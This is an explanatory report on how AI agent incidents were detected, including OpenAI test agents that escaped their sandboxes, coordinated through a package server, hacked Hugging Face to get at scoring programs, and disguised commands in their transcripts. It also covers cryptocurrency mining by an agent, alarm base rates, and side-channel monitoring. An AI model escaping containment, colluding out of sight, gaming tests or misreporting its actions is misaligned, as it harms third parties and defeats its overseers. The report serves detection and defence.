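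In one case, the agent opened an outbound tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. It also used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which took computing power away from training and raised costs. The researchers don't say whether anyone noticed the mining in GPU readings or on a bill. An alarm for GPUs that are busy without a booking would probably not have gone off, because the training job had booked these GPUs and was supposed to keep them busy. Mining is easier to spot in network traffic, since a mining program usually has to stay in contact with an outside server that assigns work and collects results.

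The researchers don't say how long they took to identify the agent as the cause. They give no dates, and the only time they mention is "early one morning." The violations recurred over several training runs before the team made the connection, so it may well have taken days or weeks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents installed software through an internal package server, which keeps copies of common programs and fetches new ones from outside when necessary.

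Many of the tasks may have been impossible, and 198 of them had never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for each other on the package server and used it to reach the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find something that would help them pass the test. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code.

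METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

### Warnings at OpenAI before the attack

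People at OpenAI had seen parts of this behavior weeks earlier. The first message on the package server dates from May 12. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI's report doesn't say how the team noticed or whom it told.

On June 27, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many ports to find out which services respond. The alert came within about 28 hours of agents taking administrator control of the package server the previous evening. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. They therefore understood much of what was happening two weeks before the attack, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

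OpenAI doesn't explain this decision. Alerts are harder to interpret when the permitted work resembles an attack. Port sweeps are normal in a test of hacking skills, so this alert may have looked like evidence that the test was working.

The next sign came late on July 4, a Saturday and a US public holiday, when the package server stopped working because the agents had used it so heavily. The following day, a monitoring alert led staff to investigate, and they found an unauthorized administrator account and other evidence of a break-in. By then the agents had controlled the server for about nine days. Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and removed the shared password the agents had been using.

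This was the closest traffic volume came to exposing the agents, but staff noticed the outage, not the growing number of requests. An alarm for unusually heavy use of the server might have gone off earlier, but OpenAI's report doesn't say whether one existed.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't recognize that the agents had a message board or why it mattered. A team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June, so the information seems not to have been passed on within the company. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8.

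On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect to the internet. The agent later connected by another route. OpenAI's report mentions the block but no alert, even though these machines should have had no internet traffic. The report lists no alerts between the outage and July 19, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of these signals. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

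### Hugging Face noticed the attack first

The agents first got internal data from one of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. They ran their first command there at 16:07 the same day. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

Hugging Face noticed the attack without any help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) explains that the company uses language models to separate real problems from everyday noise in its security data. This system flagged the attack by connecting several signals, which the disclosure doesn't list.

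The disclosure also gives no time for the first alert. According to the post, the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday, July 13, since the post was published on a Thursday. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the agents' last action at 14:14 UTC that Monday, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face therefore recognized the attack and shut it down less than 58 hours after the first loss of data.

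The company may have lost some of that time because it was the weekend. It says one of its later improvements is that a serious alert now reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this alert did not.

Hugging Face then had to find out what the intruder had done. While stopping the attack, it had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) both discuss the reconstructions that followed. The version Schneier quotes covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face had language models read the logs, which it says took hours instead of days. Commercial models refused because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the company used an openly available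 model on its own machines.

By July 16, Hugging Face knew that the intruder was a group of AI agents, because thousands of actions had come from many short-lived sandboxes. It didn't know which model the agents used or who was running them. A victim's logs can show what an intruder did in great detail without showing whose computers the intruder was running on.

### How OpenAI made the connection

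OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. OpenAI had no idea then that its own agents were responsible.

On Sunday, July 19, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's cybersecurity tool flagged unusual requests to the access-control system from accounts belonging to the package server. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own machines. The alert, which was not directly related to Hugging Face, led staff to another ExploitGym test. They began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

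In those hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the cybersecurity tool that had just raised the alarm. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with monitoring, but OpenAI doesn't report that the agents tried to.

On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in on its own systems. Willison points out that this was how OpenAI learned it had caused the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account during its investigation, which made a coincidence very unlikely.

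OpenAI recognized its own part in the theft of Hugging Face's data nine days after the first theft. That was 23 days after the port-sweep alert and nearly eight weeks after its internal team saw agents using the message board. The final step, comparing the credentials, required information from both companies and happened only because OpenAI had asked for something else.

### Why power and chip readings played no part

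Neither company mentions a power meter, GPU counter or job record raising suspicion. Even careful monitoring of these would probably have shown nothing unusual. The attack ran on the chips as ordinary inference, and the job was scheduled and belonged to the right team because OpenAI had started the tests itself.

The attackers were also a small part of the workload. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If it launched 20,000, the 700 that joined the attack were 3.5% of them, too few to stand out in a reading from a whole rack or building.

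An alarm for long runs would have flagged difficult tasks as much as misbehavior. OpenAI found that agents with a larger allowance of reasoning tokens were more likely to join the message board, and long reasoning uses more GPU time. But OpenAI had given its agents large allowances to find out the most they could do, and an honest agent struggling with an impossible task would also use up its allowance. About 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones that no model had ever solved.

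Outbound volume wasn't much help either. The largest file mentioned in OpenAI's report is a 731-megabyte private dataset that the agents took from a Hugging Face user's account. Hugging Face hosts large files for public download, and one download of the 115-gigabyte model from the first section would be more than 150 times as large. The agents also passed commands and results through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own website, so some of this traffic went to an address that Hugging Face's servers had good reason to contact.

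That traffic was unusually regular, however. A program that the agents installed on the servers checked for new commands every five seconds, or 17,280 requests a day from each machine. A network monitor could look for this pattern much as a power monitor looks for training steps. But updates and health checks also run on fixed schedules, and neither company reports that the regularity helped to detect the attack.

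The content of the agents' written reasoning would probably have given an earlier warning. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read its models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in that reasoning. But OpenAI made the claim after it studied the incident and improved its monitoring, and it gives no false-alarm rate. Normally, only the developer could run such a check.

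### How far outsiders can check the timeline

Most of what is known about OpenAI's alerts comes from OpenAI. The METR investigation didn't cover OpenAI's detection and response, the events in May or the attack on OpenAI's machines on July 19. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues give June 26 as the official start, but nearly all the records they read were from July 7 or later. They also had no access to OpenAI's report before it was published. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings but didn't specify which alerts or times CrowdStrike checked.

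The timeline of the attack itself is more reliable, because two companies reconstructed it from different logs and their accounts agree on its main stages and on when it ended. OpenAI is also unlikely to have invented warnings that it had failed to act on. It could more easily have left some out, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

Some of the agents' own records are unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had looked for ways to make it appear that they had run a different command than they had. They succeeded in places in roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs its monitors see. Both statements could be true if the log correctly recorded a command that didn't do what it appeared to do. A firewall or another company's server would still have recorded the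 resulting connection, which is a good reason to compare an agent's transcript with records it can't influence.

### Other cases in 2026

Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic's July 30 disclosure described break-ins at three organizations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. The earliest test took place in April, at least three months before the public heard about it. The timing of the two announcements suggests that the attack prompted the companies to search old records that nobody had been monitoring for break-ins.

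OpenAI's agents also gained access to a Medicare portal in June, but the company didn't learn of it until August. An incident on September 20 came to light much faster. An agent in a training run got past a filter on DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident within five days.

In September, Google reported finding similar misuse by outside intruders, who ran AI on their victims' cloud machines. If the AI runs on a victim's own GPUs, comparing telemetry with bookings is much more likely to expose it than it was at OpenAI.

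### Signals, observers and delays

The table lists the signals from ROME and the attack on Hugging Face. It omits incidents that nobody noticed and those that companies noticed but did not disclose. Firewalls and security tools produced most of the alarms, but these incidents also involved a lot of suspicious network activity. A stolen model running on spare GPUs with little such activity would be less likely to trigger these tools, and so less likely to appear in the table. The delays may also be misleadingly short, because the incidents that take longest to notice have not been noticed yet.

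| Activity | First signal | Who saw it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's mining and tunnel | Firewall alerts about network traffic | Alibaba Cloud's firewall, then the training team | Not published |
| Agents' message board at OpenAI | Not published | An internal OpenAI team | About two weeks after the first message |
| Agents' control of OpenAI's package server | Port-sweep alert | OpenAI's on-call staff | Under 28 hours, but the test continued |
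| The same control, recognized as a break-in | Server outage | OpenAI's incident responders | About nine days |
| Attack on Hugging Face, seen by the victim | Several security signals combined | Hugging Face's security team | Under 58 hours, including shutdown |
| Attack on Hugging Face, seen by the operator | Alert about access requests, then matching credentials | OpenAI's security staff, with Hugging Face's help | Nine days |

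## False alarms and what staff can do with an alarm

Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff understood much of what its agents were doing and let the test continue. Staff who monitor a large data center would constantly have to decide whether to let work continue after an alarm, and nearly all of the alarms would turn out to be harmless. The number of false alarms depends partly on how good the detector is and partly on how rare the prohibited work is.

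### One prohibited job in 10,000

Suppose a data center runs 10,000 jobs a day and one of them is prohibited training. Its staff use the NVML classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built, which flagged 98.9% of training and 3.06% of other work. On an average day they would get

1 × 0.989 ≈ 1 true alarm
9,999 × 0.0306 ≈ 306 false alarms

Each alarm then has about a 1 in 310 chance of being true. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change that chance. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, roughly 300 times lower.

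In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.4% of the windows the classifier flagged came from training. Their figures imply that a little over half of the test windows were training, so a flag was usually right. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking how rare real cases are. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe the low base rate of real attacks as a main reason security analysts still get more false alarms than they can handle.

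The example treats the published rates as if they applied to whole jobs, but Rahman and Tajdari measured them on 30-second test windows, not in a working data center. A one-hour job contains 120 such windows. If errors were random, the share of harmless one-hour jobs with at least one false flag would be

1 − 0.9694¹²⁰ ≈ 98%

More likely, the errors cluster, with most jobs never flagged and a few unusual ones flagged constantly. Accuracy stayed between 98.2 and 99.0% as the windows grew from 15 seconds to two minutes, whereas random errors should have become rarer with more data. If so, staff could investigate each unusual program once and add it to a list of exceptions, but someone could later disguise a training run as one of those programs.

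Most data centers also allow some training. If 2,000 of the 10,000 jobs are lawful training runs, the classifier will flag about 1,978 of them every day. Security analysts call this kind of alert a benign trigger, because the detector worked correctly but the activity is legitimate. Staff therefore need a list of approved jobs to check the alarms against. Removing the approved jobs leaves about 245 false alarms, plus the prohibited job if it isn't on the list. If somebody trains a forbidden model under the name of an approved job, staff who rely on the list will clear it.

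### From one chip to 10,000

Kimpson's current-based monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,136 alarms an hour

or about 27,000 a day. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) uses ten minutes per alert to estimate how many analysts a company needs. On that basis, these alarms would keep nearly 570 people busy on eight-hour shifts.

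However, this rate is based on a single alarm in 8.8 hours. If false alarms occur at random, the 90% interval for 10,000 chips is about 60 to 5,400 an hour. The alarm also came from an idle GPU. For chips busy with decode, the upper limit is 6.3 alarms per chip per hour, or 63,000 an hour across the fleet.

Longer observation would narrow this range. If a monitor runs for T hours without a false alarm, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ T per hour, at the 95% confidence level. To show that 10,000 chips would together raise less than one false alarm an hour, a tester would need 30,000 hours without an alarm. This would take 3.4 years on one chip or 30 hours on a thousand. Pooling chips this way assumes that their alarms are independent, but a software update could set off many at once.

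### Fewer alarms, more missed cases

Staff can reduce the number of alarms by making the rule stricter. A training run on 64 GPUs should affect the readings of all 64, so the monitor could raise an alarm only when at least half of a job's GPUs look suspicious. This would remove most isolated errors, but it would also miss someone training on two GPUs within a larger job. The monitor could also wait for an hour of suspicious readings before raising an alarm. An hour's delay matters little if the hidden run lasts for weeks, but the monitor would miss a run that trains in short bursts.

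Kimpson tried several rules, ranging from 2 suspicious windows out of 3 to 5 out of 5. Every rule caught all 188 scored training episodes, with at most two false alarms during decode and four during idle time. The rules were similar, and the recordings were too short to show when a stricter rule would start to miss training.

The other option is to raise the threshold for flagging a job. This table shows the trade-off for the same 10,000 jobs, using measured rates in the first row and invented rates in the others.

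| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is true | Chance of missing the prohibited job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 3.06% | 306 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 1% | 100 | 0.9% | 5% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 10 | 7% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 1 | 33% | 50% |

A small team might do better with the third row than the first, because it can investigate ten alarms properly but may well overlook the true one among 306.

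### Alert overload in security teams

Security operations centers, the teams that watch a company's computers for break-ins, already deal with many false alarms. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied the nine-person team at a supercomputing center in Illinois. Its network monitor produced 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, with daily totals ranging from 24,000 to 134,000. Only about 0.01% were connected with successful attacks. About 49% were benign triggers, and at least 27% came from attacks that failed. The monitor couldn't have detected 4 of the 11 successful attacks in that period.

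Surveys of other organizations suggest that the problem is widespread. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge, up from 64% a year earlier. According to CIO Dive, a survey for the AI company Crogl found that businesses receive an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigate 37% of them, which leaves 63% uninvestigated. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* puts the uninvestigated share at only about 28%. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, so neither number is very reliable. In Prophet Security's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to matter.

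The median time for a thorough investigation is about 45 minutes, according to Prophet Security. At that rate, the 306 false alarms in the example would take 230 hours of work a day, enough to occupy 29 analysts full time. Ndichu and colleagues describe overloaded teams that suppress whole categories of alert or look only at those their software rates as severe, and an intruder can exploit either habit.

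People may also get worse at recognizing real alarms when real ones are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier study in which participants practiced on simulated alarms. In one group's training set, 52% of the alarms were real, and in the other's, 12% were. When both groups then judged a set with 32% real alarms, the first group caught more of the real ones and mistook fewer false ones for real. Data-center staff would train on far fewer real cases than either group, so managers might want to add staged ones.

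### Following an alarm through a night shift

Suppose the classifier flags training at 2:10 a.m. on eight GPUs in a cluster meant for inference. The analyst on duty first compares the power the chips report with the reading on the rack's power meter. If the rack's power hasn't risen, the monitor may be faulty. If it has risen much more than the chips report, the analyst should escalate at once.

Next come the job record, the maintenance log and the list of approved training. In this case, the account has approval only for inference.

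The analyst then calls the account's owner on a number from the staff directory, because an intruder who has taken over the account could answer a message sent to it. The owner may have forgotten to declare a test, or may be asleep and not answer. If the owner is the culprit, the call will alert them, so an analyst who suspects the owner should look for other evidence and speak to a manager before calling.

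That evidence should come from a different source, such as the firewall or the log of who opened the weights. Each new sign changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (how often prohibited jobs show the sign ÷ how often harmless flagged jobs do)

With the classifier's alarm alone, the odds of a real violation are about 1 to 309. Suppose the owner can't explain the activity in 60% of prohibited cases and 1% of harmless ones. If the owner has no explanation, the odds rise to about 1 to 5. Suppose also that half of prohibited jobs send data to a new address, compared with 5% of harmless ones. If this job does so too, the odds rise to about 2 to 1. These percentages are invented, and the calculation overstates the odds if both signs have the same cause, such as a new version of the software that the owner doesn't know about.

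In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested how well software can combine signs like these. The software ranked a security alert higher if, for example, several different detection rules had gone off on the same machine within a short time, or if that kind of alert was rare. Averaged over eight datasets, it ranked a real alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% when it used only the severity level. At those rates, a real alert in a queue with 306 false ones would have about 24 of them ahead of it on average, instead of 86. Most of the data came from test networks, and none of it was chip telemetry, so a data center might not see the same improvement.

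If the activity is still unexplained, the analyst escalates to the incident response lead and hands over the times, the readings and the names of everyone contacted.

The sequence also depends on one analyst being able to see the power meter, the job record and the firewall, which usually belong to different teams. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that only 24% of security teams had shared dashboards and workflows with IT or network operations, and only 16% fully covered building systems and other "smart" equipment. Crowley's list of what prompts a team to respond includes news reports and warnings about dismissed employees, but no power or cooling readings.

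### Who may suspend a job

Slurm lets administrators pause or cancel any user's job, but an analyst with that access may not have permission to use it. Operators seldom publish their rules on who may stop a job, and neither SANS report covers this. Lemon reports that only 13% of organizations have fully automated their response to threats, probably because they worry about false positives and disrupting the business. Another 66% have automated part of it.

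The Illinois center responded gradually to a break-in in November 2021, when an intruder got into one of its servers through a badly configured database and used the server to scan other machines. The security team first blocked traffic to and from the server. After confirming that the intruder had downloaded a malicious file, the team suspended related servers and blocked access to the database. About six weeks after the break-in, it shut the server down and restored a copy for investigators to examine. Since 2020 the center has also had equipment that automatically blocks the addresses behind some alerts. Blocking an address is easier to undo than canceling a job, which may be why the center was willing to automate it.

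An outside verifier normally can't suspend anything. Kimpson compares an alarm to an "anomaly" in nuclear inspections, which obliges inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation. The operator may have made an honest mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declaration. A cloud provider can usually cut off a customer, but if it is wrong, it may break its contract and lose the customer.

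The cost of a mistaken stop depends mainly on the size of the job. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, pausing eight GPUs for an hour wastes $16, while pausing a 29,000-GPU training run wastes $58,000. Staff who paused 309 harmless eight-GPU jobs to catch one prohibited job would waste about $5,000, far less than one mistaken pause of the large run. Canceling a job wastes more than pausing it, because the job also loses all work since its last checkpoint. For a chatbot service, the main harm is the outage for its users.

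### Acting on a mismatch or waiting

Staff have reason to act quickly on an alarm because some harm takes less time than an investigation. At 10 gigabits per second, an intruder can copy a one-terabyte model in 13 minutes, while the median investigation takes 45 minutes. Waiting also gives an intruder time to obtain more passwords or disable the monitoring.

Waiting has advantages too. Most mismatches come from restarts, tests and bad records, and if staff keep interrupting legitimate work, their managers may switch the monitor off. Stopping a job can also erase evidence in the machine's memory and alert an intruder who has access to other machines. If staff watch for a few hours, they may learn how far the break-in extends.

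Staff can respond to an alarm without canceling the job. They can block its outbound traffic, which a training run can usually tolerate for an hour, and save a copy of the machine's memory before they pause anything. These steps are justified even at night if GPUs are busy with no booking and staff have ruled out a restart or a test, because no customer is likely to lose work. If only the classifier has flagged a booked job, staff can usually wait for its owner to answer, provided that somebody watches the job's outbound traffic in the meantime.

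## What the signals cannot reveal about purpose or intention

If the owner of a flagged job says it is an approved training run, the analyst will usually close the alarm. That answer explains the reading and shows that someone with authority knew about the job, but it doesn't show whether the finished model will be safe or what it will do once people give it tasks.

### Four separate questions

People who ask whether a workload is dangerous may mean any of four questions, and the signals help answer some much more than others.

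| Question | Signals that help | What else an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Is it training? | Rhythm of the power draw, chip counters, supply current | Examples of disguised training, if the operator may be hiding it |
| Is it authorized? | The same readings, plus job records and network destinations | A list of approved work |
| Is it dangerous? | Size of the run, outbound traffic | The training data, the requests and answers, tests of the model |
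| What does the model aim at? | None directly | The model's reasoning, its behavior in many situations, its training history |

Here, a model's aims are the outcomes it tends to work toward across different tasks, regardless of what its developers intended. The word doesn't imply that the model has feelings or wishes.

A workload can be training or inference, authorized or unauthorized, and dangerous or harmless, in almost any combination. A student who trains a birdsong classifier on a university cluster without permission endangers nobody. OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 was an authorized inference job, and it led to a break-in at another company.

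### Two training runs with the same arithmetic

Power and chip readings depend mainly on how much arithmetic the chips do, in what pattern and when. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹, operations whatever numbers they contain. What a model learns depends on those numbers. Two training runs can therefore do the same operations at the same times and still produce models that behave in opposite ways.

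Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights twice on the same H200, using a different dataset of 6,000 programming questions and answers each time. The answers in the first dataset contain secure code, and the answers in the second contain code with security holes that the text doesn't mention. The software pads or cuts every example to 512 tokens and uses eight examples per step, or 4,096 tokens. As in the earlier current probe example, each step takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations and half a second, followed by a weight update of about 23 milliseconds. Each run needs 750 steps, 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations and six and a half minutes.

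The runs differ in their gradients. Suppose that a certain weight starts at 0.500, the learning rate is 0.01, and the gradient is 0.2 with the secure examples and −0.2 with the insecure ones. In the simplest form of the update, the new weight is

secure code: 0.500 − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.498
insecure code: 0.500 − 0.01 × (−0.2) = 0.502

The chip does one multiplication and one subtraction in each case, but the weight moves in opposite directions.

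In real datasets, secure and insecure answers may differ in length. If the insecure answers were 5% shorter and the software didn't pad the examples, each training step would take slightly less time, and a careful observer could tell the runs apart. The observer would learn only that the examples differed in length, not which ones had the security holes.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes training pairs of models much like these from four model families, two in OpenAI's GPT series and two in Alibaba's Qwen series. In each family, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on insecure code and another on secure code, with the same settings. They then asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had GPT-4o score how well aligned the answers were, meaning roughly how well they fit what people want from a model. In all four families, scores fell after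 training on insecure code.

The original experiment, by Betley and colleagues in 2025, suggests that even the code may not be enough to predict the result. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models trained on insecure code began to give toxic answers to questions unrelated to programming. Secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did insecure code framed as educational. An inspector who saw the code without the surrounding conversation could therefore have misjudged its effect on the model. These experiments didn't measure power draw, so the claim that the readings would match rests on the arithmetic.

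### A harmful request and a harmless one

The same reasoning applies to inference. Suppose two customers each send 60 tokens to an 8-billion-weight model and receive 400 tokens back. One asks for an email in which a bank warns its customers about fraud, and the other asks for an email that pretends to come from the bank and requests customers' passwords.

For either request, prefill takes about 2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 60 ≈ 10¹² operations and decode takes about 6.4 × 10¹². At two bytes per weight, the chip reads 16 gigabytes from memory for each new token, which takes an H200 about 3.3 milliseconds. Each answer takes around 1.3 seconds and leaves the building as about 1.6 kilobytes of text. On a busy server, the GPU would process both requests alongside many others, so neither would have its own power trace.

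If the model refused the fraudulent request in 30 tokens, decode would last only a tenth of a second. Somebody who could see individual requests might notice a customer who received many very short answers. But short answers are also common in ordinary use, and this clue is absent in the case that matters most, when the model complies with a harmful request.

### Small differences in power, and the design of the model

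The two fine-tuning runs do the same number of operations, but on different values. In the measurements by Kimpson and colleagues, extreme choices of values changed the energy per operation by a factor of almost two.

Training runs on two sets of programming examples would probably differ far less, because both start from the same weights and process similar text. The difference could easily be smaller than the 2 to 3% difference between one A100 and another. To use it, an inspector would need recordings of both kinds of training under nearly identical conditions, and the operator could hide it by varying the clock speed.

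Other physical signals reveal more. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a GPU's electromagnetic emissions reveal the network it is running. Kimpson and colleagues cite it as showing that an observer can recover a model's architecture, such as its arrangement of layers, from the chip's magnetic field. Nanowerk (2026) reports on a newer long-range attack of this kind that won an award at a leading security conference.

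An inspector could use such a method to check whether a chip is running the declared type of model. It wouldn't distinguish the two fine-tuned models, because they have the same architecture. Recovering the weights would be more useful, since the inspector could then run and test the model, but it would also mean stealing the model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that have recovered weights through side channels, though many of the experts RAND consulted considered side channels too slow to leak a whole large model.

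### Recovering text

Physical signals might even reveal the text a model is processing or generating. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) studies mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which contain many small subnetworks called experts. To save computation, a router in each layer sends each token to only a few experts. The choice depends on the token and its context, so it carries information about the text.

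Nuriyev and Kulp used gpt-oss-20b, a model with 24 layers of 32 experts each, in which every layer picks four experts per token. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so one layer's choice can carry at most log₂ 35,960, or about 15 bits, and all 24 layers can carry at most 363 bits. From the choices the model actually made, they estimated a tighter upper limit of 206 bits. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes at most about 18 bits, so the expert choices could carry more than enough information to identify it.

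The researchers ran the model on 100 million tokens of web text and recorded which experts it used. They then trained a decoder, a separate neural network, to reconstruct the text from those records. A simple decoder that processed one token at a time got 63.1% of tokens right. One that processed 32 tokens together got 91.2% right on text outside its training data. When the researchers replaced some of the recorded experts with random ones, accuracy fell, but the decoder could still recover text.

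However, Nuriyev and Kulp started with a complete record of which experts the model used. Someone who hosts part of the model could obtain that record directly, and they cite earlier work that inferred the experts from NVIDIA's performance counters. They describe power draw and electromagnetic emissions only as plausible sources. They also didn't measure how accuracy changes with much longer texts or test the decoder on a different family of models.

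Identifying which experts a mixture-of-experts model is using from physical measurements looks difficult with the instruments in this field. If a model generates a token every three milliseconds, each of its 24 layers takes about an eighth of a millisecond. A sensor would need more than 16,000 readings a second to follow them, so NVML and building meters are far too slow. The current probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used was fast enough, but it measured the combined current of everything on the chip. Identifying experts would be easier if each had its own GPU, since an observer would only have to see which GPU was active, but with many users at once, most experts would be busy most of the time.

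### What reading the text would cost

Much of the appeal of power and telemetry monitoring is that it doesn't expose customers' data. If a monitor's recordings revealed text, a thief who copied them could read customers' conversations, and cloud providers would have much less reason to accept the monitoring.

Nuriyev and Kulp recommend that operators protect records of expert choices as carefully as the text. They also suggest ways to make the choices harder to detect, such as adding dummy calculations, balancing the work between experts and shielding the hardware. Some of these measures would also interfere with legitimate monitoring. Dummy calculations, for example, could blur the patterns that a classifier uses to recognize training.

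Even recovering the text perfectly wouldn't settle what anyone intended. An instruction to break into a server may come from the server's owner, who wants to test its security, and the proof of permission may be in a contract the model never sees. The model's answer is also incomplete evidence of its aims, because a model that behaves well in one conversation may behave differently with other tools or a harder task.

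### Training as a stand-in for danger

Whether a workload is training or inference is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. Regulators still have good reasons to look for large training runs. Few companies have enough chips for one, and developers normally need one to produce a much more capable model, so the size of a run is a rough guide to what the finished model might be able to do.

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit neatly on either side, because it alternates between generating answers and updating the weights. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, against 2N for generating one (N is the number of weights). If generation achieves 10% of the chips' peak speed and training achieves 40%, the time per token is proportional to

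generation: 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20
training: 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15

Generation then takes 57% of the chip time, or 84% if the developers train on only a quarter of the answers. These figures rest on assumed efficiencies, and the real share varies with the task, but a run that changes the weights can spend most of its time on inference.

Developers can also generate the answers on one group of GPUs and update the weights on another. A monitor on the first group would detect only inference. Network staff might notice that those chips regularly receive a new copy of the weights (16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight). Operators of ordinary inference servers have little reason to reload the weights every few minutes.

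Published accuracy figures may not carry over to such runs. The training examples in Gargiulo and Kulp's study came from full fine-tuning, training a small add-on, and a method that combines the gradients of several batches before each update. None involved reinforcement learning. Their classifier had only three categories (training, inference and non-AI work), so it would have to assign a mixed job to one of them.

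A finished model can also do harm without further training. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face were copies of an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. A rule that covered only training would not have applied to the attack itself. Data centers also do a lot of harmless training, such as fine-tuning a model to sort invoices.

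### What it took to study the agents' motives

After the attack, METR called on companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to ask what "motives" had driven the behavior and how training and deployment had produced them.

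Wijk and colleagues had an unusual amount of access. The three of them spent six days at OpenAI and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. Besides the agents' messages, they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team relied on AI agents to read them, using roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

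To find out why agents joined the attack, these AI readers examined 100 that had joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
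| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly after the scoring program, and about 30% were mainly after solutions or earlier attempts. The Decoder, in an earlier summary of OpenAI's account, had instead reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions. A developer who thought the agents only wanted solutions might lock those away, which wouldn't remove the main reason for the attack.

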